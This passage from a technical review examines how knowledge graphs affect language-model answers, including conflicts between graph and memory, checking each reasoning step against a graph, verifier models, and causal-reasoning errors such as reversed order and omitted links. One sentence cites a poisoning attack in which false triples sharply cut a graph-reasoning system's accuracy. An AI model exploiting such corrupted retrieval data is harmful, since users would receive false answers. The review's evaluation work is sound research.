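The structured prompt can also increase wrong answers, which accuracy figures alone don't show. On MuSiQue, it cut the smaller model's refusals from 52.0% to 20.6%, but accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 28.8%, while the share of wrong answers rose from 24.4% to 50.6%. A developer who would rather have no answer than a false one would need some way to catch the extra errors before adopting this prompt.

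### How much graph facts reduce false claims

Short answers give a model little room to add false details. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces OKGQA, a benchmark whose questions, such as why Nixon resigned in 1974, call for a paragraph in response. Its subgraphs come from DBpedia, a public knowledge graph. To score an answer, a language model splits it into single claims and checks each one. The FActScore measure checks claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE checks them using Google searches.

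Without a graph, 55.3% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, as measured by FActScore. The figure rose to 72.5% with separate triples, 75.6% with paths and 75.3% with a connected subgraph. Four smaller models each gained 19 to 23 points with the form that worked best for them. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without outside facts did not help (54.3%), and a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages reached 69.5%.

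The gain was smaller under SAFE, where GPT-4o rose from 82.5% with no graph to 90.8% with a subgraph. FActScore may be biased toward answers that use the graph, because it checks claims against Wikipedia, where DBpedia gets its facts. Both measures check claims against outside sources rather than the retrieved triples, so they don't show whether a true claim came from the graph or the model's memory.

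Sui and colleagues then damaged the graphs by deleting links, attaching them to the wrong entities, swapping their relations or replacing a relation with a similar but false one. Triples and paths helped until about half the links were damaged, or about 40% when relations were replaced. Beyond that, the model did better reasoning step by step with no graph. Connected subgraphs were less affected by the damage.

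Random damage to a graph often misses the triple that a question depends on, and a model may recognise false links about famous people and events, so we can't conclude that a graph with 40% false links is good enough. Deliberate damage is much more harmful. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* cites an attack by Zhao and colleagues in which false triples cut the F1 of Reasoning on Graphs from 70% to 38%.

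### What models do when the graph contradicts them

Dell’Oro carried out something close to run 4 on a large scale. The thesis took 1,462 WebQSP questions and replaced each correct answer throughout the question's graph. The replacement was slightly different, significantly different, comical or, in the last version, usually a meaningless string of eight characters. Years, for instance, moved by 3, 30 or 100. Each final answer then fell into one of three classes:

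- adherent, if it matched the altered graph
- resistant, if it matched the original answer
- incorrect, if it matched neither

The table gives the percentages in that order. For the unaltered graph, "adherent" simply means correct.

| Graph | Constrained, GPT-4.1-nano | Reasoning on Graphs, GPT-4.1-nano | Constrained, GPT-4.1 | Reasoning on Graphs, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87 / 0 / 13 | 80 / 0 / 20 | 88 / 0 / 12 | 91 / 0 / 9 |
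| Slight change | 64 / 10 / 26 | 50 / 21 / 30 | 60 / 13 / 27 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| Significant change | 52 / 11 / 37 | 39 / 20 / 41 | 57 / 8 / 35 | 40 / 31 / 29 |
| Comical change | 63 / 10 / 27 | 42 / 25 / 33 | 62 / 14 / 24 | 42 / 30 / 28 |
| Meaningless string | 24 / 21 / 55 | 7 / 35 / 58 | 41 / 17 / 42 | 14 / 57 / 29 |

The unaltered graph helped both models, which scored 58% (GPT-4.1-nano) and 76% (GPT-4.1) without a graph. A plausible replacement makes a better test than a meaningless string, because the models often rejected meaningless strings. Even a slight change to the graph doubled GPT-4.1-nano's incorrect answers with graph-constrained reasoning, from 13% to 26%. When a graph contradicts a model's own knowledge, the model may give an answer that neither supports.

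Graph-constrained reasoning followed the altered graph more often than Reasoning on Graphs did, but the constraint may not fully explain the difference, because the two methods also used different prompts and numbers of paths. The effect of model size is even less clear, because GPT-4.1 answered only 86 questions. It followed the graph 60% of the time after slight changes, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 70%.

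Dell'Oro also measured bias in each direction, using only questions for which the system had found a correct path. Of the questions the model got wrong by itself, prior bias is the share it still got wrong with the correct graph. For GPT-4.1-nano, this was 16% with graph-constrained reasoning and 24% with Reasoning on Graphs; for GPT-4.1, it was 24% and 11%. Of the questions the model got right by itself, context bias is the share where it switched to the altered answer. Excluding the meaningless strings, context bias was 59% to 76% with graph-constrained reasoning and 46% to 57% with Reasoning on Graphs.

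The prior bias figures are doubtful. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the answers marked wrong when the model had no graph and found that 44 were valid, mostly because the benchmark's answers were incomplete or outdated. The measure also counts any wrong final answer, even one that differs from the model's first answer, so it doesn't separate keeping a prior answer from ordinary misreading.

The thesis's results match Zarrinkia's on where most errors arise. On the unaltered graph, GPT-4.1-nano had a correct path available in 70% of its errors with graph-constrained reasoning and 60% of its errors with Reasoning on Graphs. The shares were higher on the altered graphs, but the errors counted there include resistant answers, which are true.

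### Whether to trust memory or the graph

If a model ignores the graph, it repeats what it learned in training, including outdated facts. Always following the graph makes it repeat errors such as the invented triple about Firm A, even when it learned the correct facts in training.

According to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), existing methods favor either the model's memory or the supplied context and do not adapt the balance to the case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models themselves do vary, tending to rely on memory for well-known facts and to defer to the context when they are less confident. An auditor who runs the altered-triple test only on famous facts may therefore overestimate how strongly the system would resist altered triples in a company's private data.

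Which source deserves more trust depends on how often each is right when they disagree, and this can differ greatly from their overall accuracy. Suppose that a graph is right about 95% of facts and a model about 90%, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same error. They disagree on 14.5% of facts:

- The graph is right and the model wrong on 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10).
- The model is right and the graph wrong on 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90).
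- Both are wrong on 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10).

The graph is right in only about 66% of the disagreements (9.5/14.5), so always following it would give a wrong answer in about a third of them. If the facts instead concern a private supply chain and the model alone gets only 10% of them right, the graph is right in about 94% of the disagreements, and following it is a sensible default.

When the model knows the subject well, a disagreement is better treated as a reason to check the triple. Comparing runs 1 and 2 is enough to find these cases and requires one extra call per question. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) automates a similar search by turning retrieved text into triples and using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to find those that conflict with the model's knowledge. The check should cover the triple's date as well as its source, since both answers may be true, but at different times.

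*Reasoning on Graphs* includes a question about the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. Without the graph, ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park, where the St. Louis Cardinals played that year. With the graph, the answer was Busch Stadium, the team's present home and the benchmark's answer. ChatGPT recalled the 1946 stadium correctly but misinterpreted which year the question meant, an error the paper presents as a hallucination.

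## Checking each step of an answer against the graph

A model can give the right answer and a faulty explanation for it. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the currency of the country that also used the Brazilian cruzado. A model first stated that the cruzado was the currency of Brazil from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil is the country where people used the cruzado. It correctly answered "Brazilian real", but both steps state the same fact and neither mentions the real.

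Comparing only the final answers from the four runs doesn't reveal this kind of fault. That requires comparing the steps with the graph, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote a program to do so.

### Turning an explanation into a path

The program needs explanations in a regular format, so the prompt includes five worked examples with numbered steps. Each step should state one fact. The program then works as follows:

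1. It finds the ten triples in the graph that are closest in meaning to the step and scores each as (s + h + t)/3. Here s is the similarity in meaning between the step and the triple, while h and t measure how well the names of the triple's two entities match the wording of the step, from 0 to 1.
2. It keeps the triple with the highest score. If that score is below 0.7, the step counts as a factual error.
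3. If every step passes, the program checks that each triple starts with the entity where the previous one ended.
4. If the triples connect, it checks the final answer.

The reasoning counts as sound only if it passes every check. In the cruzado example, both steps match the same triple, which links the cruzado to Brazil. The second step therefore starts at the cruzado again instead of Brazil, so the explanation fails the connection check.

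### Recognising sound paths and writing them

Nguyen and colleagues first tested whether models could tell valid paths from invalid ones by showing each model a question, its answer and a path. The invalid paths contained a randomly replaced entity, had their triples in the wrong order, or belonged to a different question. With no examples in the prompt, six models scored between 75% and 93% on Complex WebQuestions, and the researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge they needed to reason.

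The low end of that range is unimpressive, because a model that rejected every path would score 75%. The score gives equal weight to four kinds of path, three of them invalid. Llama 2 70B scored 78% while accepting only 19% of the valid paths. The best model, Vicuna 33B, showed some skill, accepting 84% of the valid paths and rejecting at least 90% of each invalid kind.

In the other test, the models wrote their own explanations for questions that needed at least two hops, 1,421 from Complex WebQuestions and 1,813 from GrailQA. The table gives F1 scores for answers and for sound reasoning.

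| Model | Complex WebQuestions, answers | Complex WebQuestions, reasoning | GrailQA, answers | GrailQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5 | 19.4 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 40.4 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

The gap between answer and reasoning scores averaged about 16 points on both datasets. The paper's other figures imply that ChatGPT's reasoning failed the check in about a quarter of its correct answers on Complex WebQuestions and more than four fifths on GrailQA. Better prompts improved both scores but didn't close the gap.

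Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap widens as models grow, and suggest that larger models can more often answer correctly without having to reason. The GrailQA results fit this pattern, with gaps of 12 to 14 points for the two smallest models and more than 19 for the two largest. The gap did not consistently widen with size on Complex WebQuestions, where ChatGPT's was about the same as Qwen 7B's and the mid-sized Vicuna's was the largest.

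Every model's reasoning score on GrailQA was below 5, which also raises doubts about the check. Two PhD students judged 100 of ChatGPT's explanations by hand, all from Complex WebQuestions. The check accepted 84% of the reasoning they considered sound and rejected 96% of what they considered unsound. The researchers made no such comparison for GrailQA. To keep the graph small, they built it from the facts behind the benchmarks' own queries, so a model that reasoned from other true facts could fail the check.

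### Right answers with bad steps in newer models

All six models are now obsolete. Later studies show that the gap persists, but they measure the problem differently, so they can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since 2024.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label 2,044 steps in 437 explanations from ten models, which answered from text passages instead of a graph. Of the explanations with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. The researchers deliberately chose explanations on which automatic judges disagreed, so this rate is not typical. In open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, 23.8% of steps were unsupported, compared with 43.7% in models with 7 to 14 billion. This is compatible with a widening gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy, since answers can improve faster than steps do.

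*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that larger models followed the complete correct sequence of hops only 45% to 65% of the time on MuSiQue, although their answers were relatively accurate. On the easier 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models followed the complete correct sequence on about 80% of questions.

Agents, models that search over several turns, can also answer correctly without retrieving the evidence. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, compared agents' answers with the triples they had retrieved from Wikidata. Plan-on-Graph, an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in the GTSQA dataset, but its searches returned the right answer for only 35.7%. At least 9% of its correct answers must therefore have come from somewhere other than the graph. KG-R1, an agent trained with rewards for correct answers, failed to retrieve 46% of the supporting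 triples.

Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, found something similar when they gave small models a search procedure based on Think-on-Graph. When the search kept one path per question, Qwen3 8B's path ended at a correct answer for 54.7% of questions, but its written answer was correct for 70.0%. Some of the extra correct answers may have been entities earlier on the path, and the rest presumably came from the model's memory.

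### A four-step answer about the strike

The question, steps and similarity figures in this example are invented. A model receives this question about the port graph: "A strike closed a port, and a manufacturer uses the port's cargo. Which company does that manufacturer supply?" It correctly answers "the car maker" and gives four steps. Every entity name matches fully, so h and t are both 1.

| Step | Closest triple | s | Score | Connected to the previous triple? |
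|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The strike triggered the port closure. | (strike, triggered, port closure) | 0.94 | 0.98 | First step |
| 2. The port closure took place at the port. | (port closure, took place at, port) | 0.94 | 0.98 | Yes |
| 3. The port produces lithium salt. | (port, ships, lithium salt) | 0.80 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 4. The cell maker supplies the car maker. | (cell maker, supplies, car maker) | 0.97 | 0.99 | No, the previous triple ended at lithium salt |

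The program rejects this explanation because of step 4. That step is true, but nothing before it establishes that the cell maker uses the salt.

The program misses the error in step 3, where "produces" has replaced "ships". If the model added the missing link between the salt and the cell maker, the whole explanation would pass even though step 3 is false.

The scoring formula makes this almost inevitable, because when both names match, the score is (s + 2)/3, which reaches 0.7 once s reaches 0.1. Two sentences about the same two companies will nearly always be more similar than that, so "The cell maker owns the car maker" would also pass. A threshold of 0.95 would reject the step with "produces", but it would also reject true steps in unusual wording. Checking the relation separately is better, either by asking another model whether the step and the triple state the same relation, or by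 making the first model copy relation names from the graph.

The connection rule can also reject good explanations. Someone answering "Which port ships the material that the car maker's supplier uses?" would naturally start from the car maker and follow each link backwards. The program would reject that explanation because it requires every triple to start where the last one ended. A checker should allow links to be followed in both directions, and check separately that the sentence doesn't reverse who supplies whom.

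True steps fail for other reasons too. In one of the paper's cases, the question was where the writer of *The Story of My Life* died. The model correctly identified Helen Keller and said she died in Connecticut. The graph has Easton, a town in Connecticut, so the step scored only 0.57. A step that leaves out one of the two names entirely cannot score above 0.67. A step also fails if it combines two facts or if the graph lacks the triple, so an auditor should check the sources before calling a failed step false.

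A path can pass every check without answering the question. Suppose the question is where a singer's mother was born, and the model follows the singer's citizenship to France. If the mother was also born in France, the path is true and ends at the right answer, but it is about the singer instead of the mother.

A checker can compare a model's path through the graph with a reference path. Hernandez and colleagues count how many links must be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. On MQuAKE questions, which needed about 2.5 links on average, the shortest route to a correct answer averaged 1.67 edits from the reference. The best of eight small models, Ministral 3 8B, picked its own links and averaged 0.36 edits. On a smaller set of questions about family relations, the model with the most correct answers did not have the most accurate paths. Some questions have several valid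 routes, so a path that differs from the reference may still be correct.

A perfect path doesn't prove that the model used it, either. Pham and colleagues distinguish between steps that the evidence supports and steps that reflect how the model reached its answer. Altering a triple, as in run 4, is a better test of whether the answer depends on the graph.

### Checking a step before the next one

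Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, check each step while the model is still working, so that an early mistake doesn't mislead the later steps. They use a second model, the verifier, which compares each new step with text passages. Although the evidence is text, each step that reports a fact should correspond to a single triple that the passages support. The verifier checks for four classes of error in a fixed order:

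1. Procedural errors: the step is repetitive or irrelevant, does no work, or continues after the answer is already clear.
2. Attribution errors: the passages contradict the step or don't support it, or the step uses an entity before linking it to the question.
3. Logical errors: the step draws an invalid conclusion from earlier steps.
4. Final answer errors: the answer doesn't follow from the steps.

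The paper's main text counts a wrong relation as a logical error, but the verifier's instructions treat it as an attribution error if the step takes the relation from a passage.

The verifier reports the first error it finds, explains it and suggests what to do next. The model can retry up to three times. In the strike example, a good verifier would stop the model at "produces" and later flag the missing link to the cell maker. Because the verifier reports only one error per step, a step that is both redundant and false counts as redundant. Procedural errors made up 64.1% of the errors it detected, but this figure partly reflects the order of the checks.

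One case shows how skipping an early step can cause a wrong answer. The question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model began with Chester Withey's death date, without establishing that he had directed either film. When the model checked its own work, it accepted this step and answered "Chester Withey" instead of naming a film. The separate verifier sent the first step back, and the model then named the right film.

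Kwon and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when the models checked themselves and 85.6% with the verifier. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the verifier raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 75.6%. Newer models gained less. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 86.7% to 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0%. Each of these comparisons used only 300 questions, too few to be confident of a three-point gain.

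It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from catching errors. The verifier advises on the next step even when the current one is correct, and its developers trained it on questions from the same three benchmarks. The five models scored between 67% and 81% without the verifier and between 84% and 86% with it. This suggests that the verifier does much of the reasoning itself. In tests on three of the models, removing its advice and leaving only the explanation of the error lowered scores by 2.0 to 7.5 points, while removing the explanation lowered them by less than one point.

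The scores also measure answers, so they don't show how many bad steps the verifier missed. Even strong models miss some. Pham and colleagues tested ten untrained judges on explanations chosen for their difficulty, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 81.5 at finding unsupported steps.

A verifier can also help when evidence is missing. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question in a smaller set and trained a version of the verifier to report the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it.

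### Training a model to turn back

In *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026), a specially trained model checks its own steps. It searches the graph for one entity at a time. If it judges the results irrelevant or wrong, it repeats the search with a "backtrack" setting switched on. The search tool then returns to the previous entity on the path and offers alternatives. If none is suitable, it goes back further, if necessary to the entity in the question.

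Suppose the invented graph also listed graphite as an input to the cell maker. Asked which port ships the supplier's material, the model might go from the car maker to the cell maker and then to graphite, where it finds no port. It would then return to the cell maker and try the lithium salt, which leads to the port.

To teach this behaviour, Wang and Yu inserted errors followed by corrections into correct chains of reasoning and fine-tuned the model on the results. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and learns from rewards. A correct answer earns 1 point, while the correct format and the first search earn 0.5 each. The total reward for searching is capped at 0.8.

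The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly.

| Method | Complex WebQuestions | WebQSP | WebQuestions | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model calls, based on Think-on-Graph | 67.7 | 82.1 | 74.2 | 61.8 |
| One continuous process, no backtracking | 75.3 | 91.9 | 84.8 | 73.6 |
| One continuous process with backtracking | 78.1 | 93.2 | 86.0 | 76.9 |

Backtracking added between 1.3 and 3.2 points, while searching and reasoning in one continuous process added between 7.6 and 11.9. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, backtracking added between 1.2 and 4.4 points.

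Backtracking works less well on an incomplete graph, because a missing link makes a correct path look wrong. If the invented graph lacked (port, ships, lithium salt), the model would abandon the correct path at the salt and might choose a worse one. Wang and Yu acknowledge that missing and false links can cause failures.

The rewards also don't discourage right answers reached through wrong steps. Such an answer earns the full 2.3 points if the model has searched twice and used the right format, whatever the searches found. A wrong answer under the same conditions still earns 1.3 points.

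Rewarding answers alone can make reasoning worse. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, its answers improved, but another model judged its steps to be less well supported, and its score for them fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for supported steps raised that score to 74.6 and improved the answers further. The harm from rewarding answers alone was smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model and absent in a 4-billion one.

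Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to graphs by rewarding an agent the first time it retrieves each supporting triple. They identify these triples by generating training questions from the graph and recording the triples behind each one. On GTSQA, this reward raised the share of supporting triples the agent retrieved from 51.4% to 58.6%, and its correct answers from 47.0% to 50.5%. When the researchers also rewarded repeat retrievals, the share of searches that fetched a supporting triple the agent already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%.

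## Recognising the common errors in causal chains

An explanation can pass every check against the graph and still give the wrong cause, because most triples don't record causes. An auditor judging an answer to "Why did the car maker cut output in April?" also needs to know the mistakes models make with statements of cause and effect.

Suppose a newspaper in the invented story explains the cut: "The car maker cut output because its cell supplier had stopped a line. The supplier stopped because it had run out of lithium salt. The salt ran out because a strike had closed the port." The article supplies the causal links that the graph lacks, but a model given the article as input can still get the chain wrong.

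### Mistaking order for cause

The invented report starts with the outcome and works back to the strike. A model that treats whichever event comes first in the text as the cause will reverse this chain. It might deny that the port closure led to the cut in output, or claim that the cut led to the closure.

To test for this error and others, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used language models to help write roughly 2,500 short stories for *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They joined events into a causal chain and had a model write one sentence for each link. Some stories followed the chain from cause to effect, and others started with the last link. In one of the backward stories, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, but the fundraiser comes first in the text. Each sentence still states its cause plainly, and people who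 read 100 of the stories worked out the right order 98% of the time.

GPT-4o did very well on the forward stories and much worse on the backward ones. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples made little difference. The study also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models date from 2024, so current models may make the error less often.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity to order in models of the same generation. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) traces such errors to models producing text one word at a time, which can lead them to misread an unfamiliar passage that doesn't put the cause before the effect.

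Some evidence suggests that newer models also have trouble with the order of events. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 360 stories, asking how every pair of events in a story related in time. The models failed most on flashbacks, where both the story and an accompanying list of events gave the later event first. The story and the list agreed on the order of 93.3% of pairs, so it is hard to tell which one misled the models. The study tested timing, not causation, but a model that confuses which event came first is likely to confuse cause and effect too.

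The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) asked nine models both "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?", which mean the same thing. They measured disagreement between the answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no agreement). Scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for links the models had proposed, and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the same links reversed.

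Order could also matter in a list of triples. A system that searches backwards from the car maker may list the outcome first and the strike last. An auditor can reverse the list, or the sentences of a report, and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model is relying on order.

### Letting memory override the stated chain

A model may also answer from what usually happens instead of what the text says. In a different report, the port closure might have raised the cell maker's output because the company had plenty of salt in stock and took orders from rivals that had none. If asked whether the closure raised output, a model that relies on parametric knowledge would answer no.

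Yamin and colleagues wrote stories of this kind. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which causes happiness, which improves cognitive function. They also built chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. For each pair of events, they first asked the model whether a causal link between them would be unusual. They then compared the model's accuracy on links that agreed with its memory and links that contradicted its memory.

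| Source of the sentences | Link and memory | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read from an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Agree | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Language model | Conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Web pages | Agree | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Web pages | Conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Some of the errors are debatable. The answer key treats each event in a chain as a cause of every later event. One CauseNet chain runs from higher prices to reduced demand to lower prices, and a reader could accept both links and still hesitate to say that higher prices cause lower prices.

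In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested whether models could combine a hypothetical premise with their own knowledge. In one example, the model is told that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and has to say whether heavy rain improves Timmy's health. The model has to supply the link between vegetables and health itself.

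GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) scored at least 90% when the premise agreed with their prior knowledge, 60% to 75% when it added new information, and close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, when it contradicted their prior knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on new premises to about 90% but barely helped with contradictory ones. Some questions are ambiguous. In one, the premise is that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the model must decide whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. A larger desert might have more cacti, but "yes" is not obviously right.

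The researchers also trained small models from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph, then fine-tuned them to use hypothetical premises. The models learned to use the premise even when it had nothing to do with the question. Training a model to follow its context can therefore cause the opposite error. In a graph-based system, the model would build an explanation on an irrelevant triple.

To detect reliance on memory, an auditor can alter a causal link and ask the question again, as in run 4.

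### Giving the model both a graph and a story

In the story tests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell further as chains grew longer, mainly when the story told events in reverse order or contradicted common knowledge. The stories stated every link correctly, so this decline is separate from the compounding of false links in a graph. Branching chains, in which one event has several effects or several causes, lowered accuracy only a little.

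Yamin and colleagues avoided most of the errors by having the model extract the whole chain from the story, then reading the answer from that chain without asking the model again. If one event came before another in the chain, the first counted as a cause of the second. With this method, GPT-4o did as well on backward stories as on forward ones.

The researchers then gave the model both the story and the chain it had extracted, and explained that each event in the chain caused all the later ones. The model only had to find two events in a list, but the gain disappeared completely on backward stories. They suspect that extracting a chain forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again lets it return to the shortcut.

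When a graph is added to a prompt that already contains source text, as in systems like KET-RAG, the model may still answer from the text and its memory as it did without the graph, even if the graph is correct. A developer can test for this by asking the same causal questions with the text alone, the graph alone and both together. If the model answers best with the graph alone, the text is interfering.

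When the only question is whether the graph records a causal route between two events, a program can answer it without a language model. In the invented graph, the program would report that the recorded causes stop at the port closure.

The experiment has limits. The researchers tested the graph and story together only on artificial stories, and they used a graph the model had extracted itself rather than a checked knowledge graph. In the CauseNet tests, the extraction prompt also helped the model a lot by listing the events and requiring a single chain containing all of them, so the model could put events in the wrong order but could not leave any two unconnected. With real news, the same instruction could cause errors, because a model that had to arrange a strike, a port closure, a football match and a cut in output in one chain would have to invent a link.

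### Leaving out links

"The car maker cut output because its supplier stopped a line" is true in the invented story but leaves out the salt, the port and the strike. Such an omission is easy to miss in an audit because nothing in the answer is false.

*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a public competition, provides the best evidence on such omissions. Systems received a news event, about 20 documents and four possible causes, and had to choose every direct cause. An exact match with the answer key earned 1 point, an incomplete answer with no wrong choices earned 0.5, and an answer with any wrong choice earned 0.

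*AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), by the winning team, analyses the errors of 14 models from seven families. It reports results on 400 development questions, 190 of which had more than one correct answer. The table shows how often three of the stronger models matched the answer key exactly.

| Model | Questions with one correct cause | Questions with several |
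|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2% | 63.7% |

Across all 14 models, the team counted 1,389 under-selections, in which a model chose too few causes, and 52 over-selections. The models made 2,660 attempts at questions with several correct causes (14 × 190), so they chose too few in about half of them.

On 42 questions, no model exactly matched the answer key. The models chose an average of 1.2 causes for these questions, while the key had an average of 2.4. The team attributes 18 of the 42 failures to incomplete chains, 11 to a preference for the nearest cause and 9 to a preference for salient causes. One of the 18 questions with incomplete chains was about martial law in South Korea. The answer key included several steps in the chain of events, but all 14 models chose only the declaration.

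The prompt probably contributed to these omissions. Its instructions were to choose all the causes that applied, but also to avoid multi-step causal chains and to choose several causes only if each was sufficient by itself. A model that followed them would leave out links that the answer key required.

The answer key is also open to dispute. Three annotators labelled each pair of events, and their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One question is why Facebook changed its name to Meta at its annual Connect event. The key lists as a cause that Zuckerberg introduced Meta at Connect 2021, but this looks like another description of the same event, so there is a good case for leaving it out of an answer.

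AILS-NTUA won the competition with a score of 0.95, but we can learn little about knowledge graphs from this result. Its retrieval graph links documents with similar meaning or wording, and contains no triples about events. Using this graph raised GPT-5.2's development score only from 0.810 to 0.818. Rules that exploit the format of the task helped more. For example, 22.9% of questions listed the same option twice, so one rule gave both copies the same answer. Other rules carried answers over between questions about the same event. On the test set, such rules raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking from 0.904 to 0.952. These rules would not help someone asking a single question about the car maker.

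Some other teams did use knowledge graphs or causal graphs. One tied for fourth place with a score of 0.88, but Cao and colleagues conclude that these systems did not consistently beat good retrieval or fine-tuning.

### Preferring the nearest or most dramatic cause

When a model names only one cause, it often picks the last event before the outcome, which in the invented story would be the stopped line at the cell maker. It may also pick the most newsworthy event, such as the strike. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the user wants to know what directly stopped production or what started the chain of events.

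One competition question asked why Taliban fighters spread across Kabul. The answer key gave the start of the US troop withdrawal, but 12 of the 14 models chose the flight of Afghanistan's president, Ashraf Ghani. Karafyllis and colleagues count this as a bias toward the nearest cause. But the competition asked for the most direct cause, and its organisers explain that, for a flood, heavy rain is a better answer than global warming. By that standard, the models' choice seems at least as good as the one in the key.

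On several questions about Brexit, the models chose the vote to leave but not the holding of the referendum, although both were in the answer key. But models don't always choose the nearest cause. On a question about Credit Suisse and another about Myanmar, at least 12 of the 14 models chose a cause that was too distant, according to the team.

The preference for dramatic causes appeared in a question about why Lebanon's prime minister resigned after the Beirut explosion. All 14 models chose the explosion that killed 200 people, and none chose the destruction of medical infrastructure, which was also in the answer key.

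An auditor can distinguish these biases from ordinary omission by checking which causes are missing across many answers. If the model usually leaves out the early links, it is probably biased towards causes close to the outcome. If it leaves out undramatic events wherever they occur in the chain, a bias towards salient events is more likely.

### Asserting causes that the source does not state

A model can also mistake two events in the same text for cause and effect. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) describes a news sentence in which a lawyer argues that an actress should be allowed to stay at a clinic until a judge approves her placement. A small model concluded that the lawyer's argument caused the approval, although the sentence does not say that the judge approved anything.

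Zhao and Yan propose a measure called the Causal Hallucination Rate, which is a model's accuracy on causally related pairs of events minus its accuracy on pairs that aren't causally related. A model that calls every pair causal scores 100, because it is right about all the causal pairs and none of the others. A negative score means the model leans toward labelling pairs as non-causal.

The next table gives results for sentences from EventStoryLine, a collection of labelled news reports. The last two columns are calculated from the rate and the average of the two accuracies, which the paper also reports.

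| Model | Causal Hallucination Rate | Causal pairs it recognised | Non-causal pairs it called causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.3 | 78% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 60.3 | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.5 | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 6.3 | 69% | 37% |

About 18% of the pairs in the test were causal. At GPT-4's error rates, only about 18% of the pairs it called causal would really be causal, so its "yes" was almost no evidence that a pair was causal. GPT-4 is now very old, and the paper does not test current frontier models. Some pairs labelled non-causal may be causal, since annotators can overlook causes that a text only implies.

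The rate can mislead if reported alone, because it is the difference between two error rates that are more informative separately. A model that answers at random scores about zero, which looks like a perfect score. The fine-tuned model's rate of 6.3 also doesn't show a trade-off. The model made far fewer false causal claims than before fine-tuning, but it missed 31% of the real causes, up from 5%.

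Sometimes the source explicitly denies a causal link. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) found that programs trained to extract causes without any examples of denials tended to turn "A does not cause B" into "A causes B". From a report that the port closure did not affect the cell maker, such a program might add (port closure, triggered, cell shortage) to the invented graph. Adding denials to the training data reduced the error. Auditors should also look for less obvious denials, such as "output rose despite the closure".

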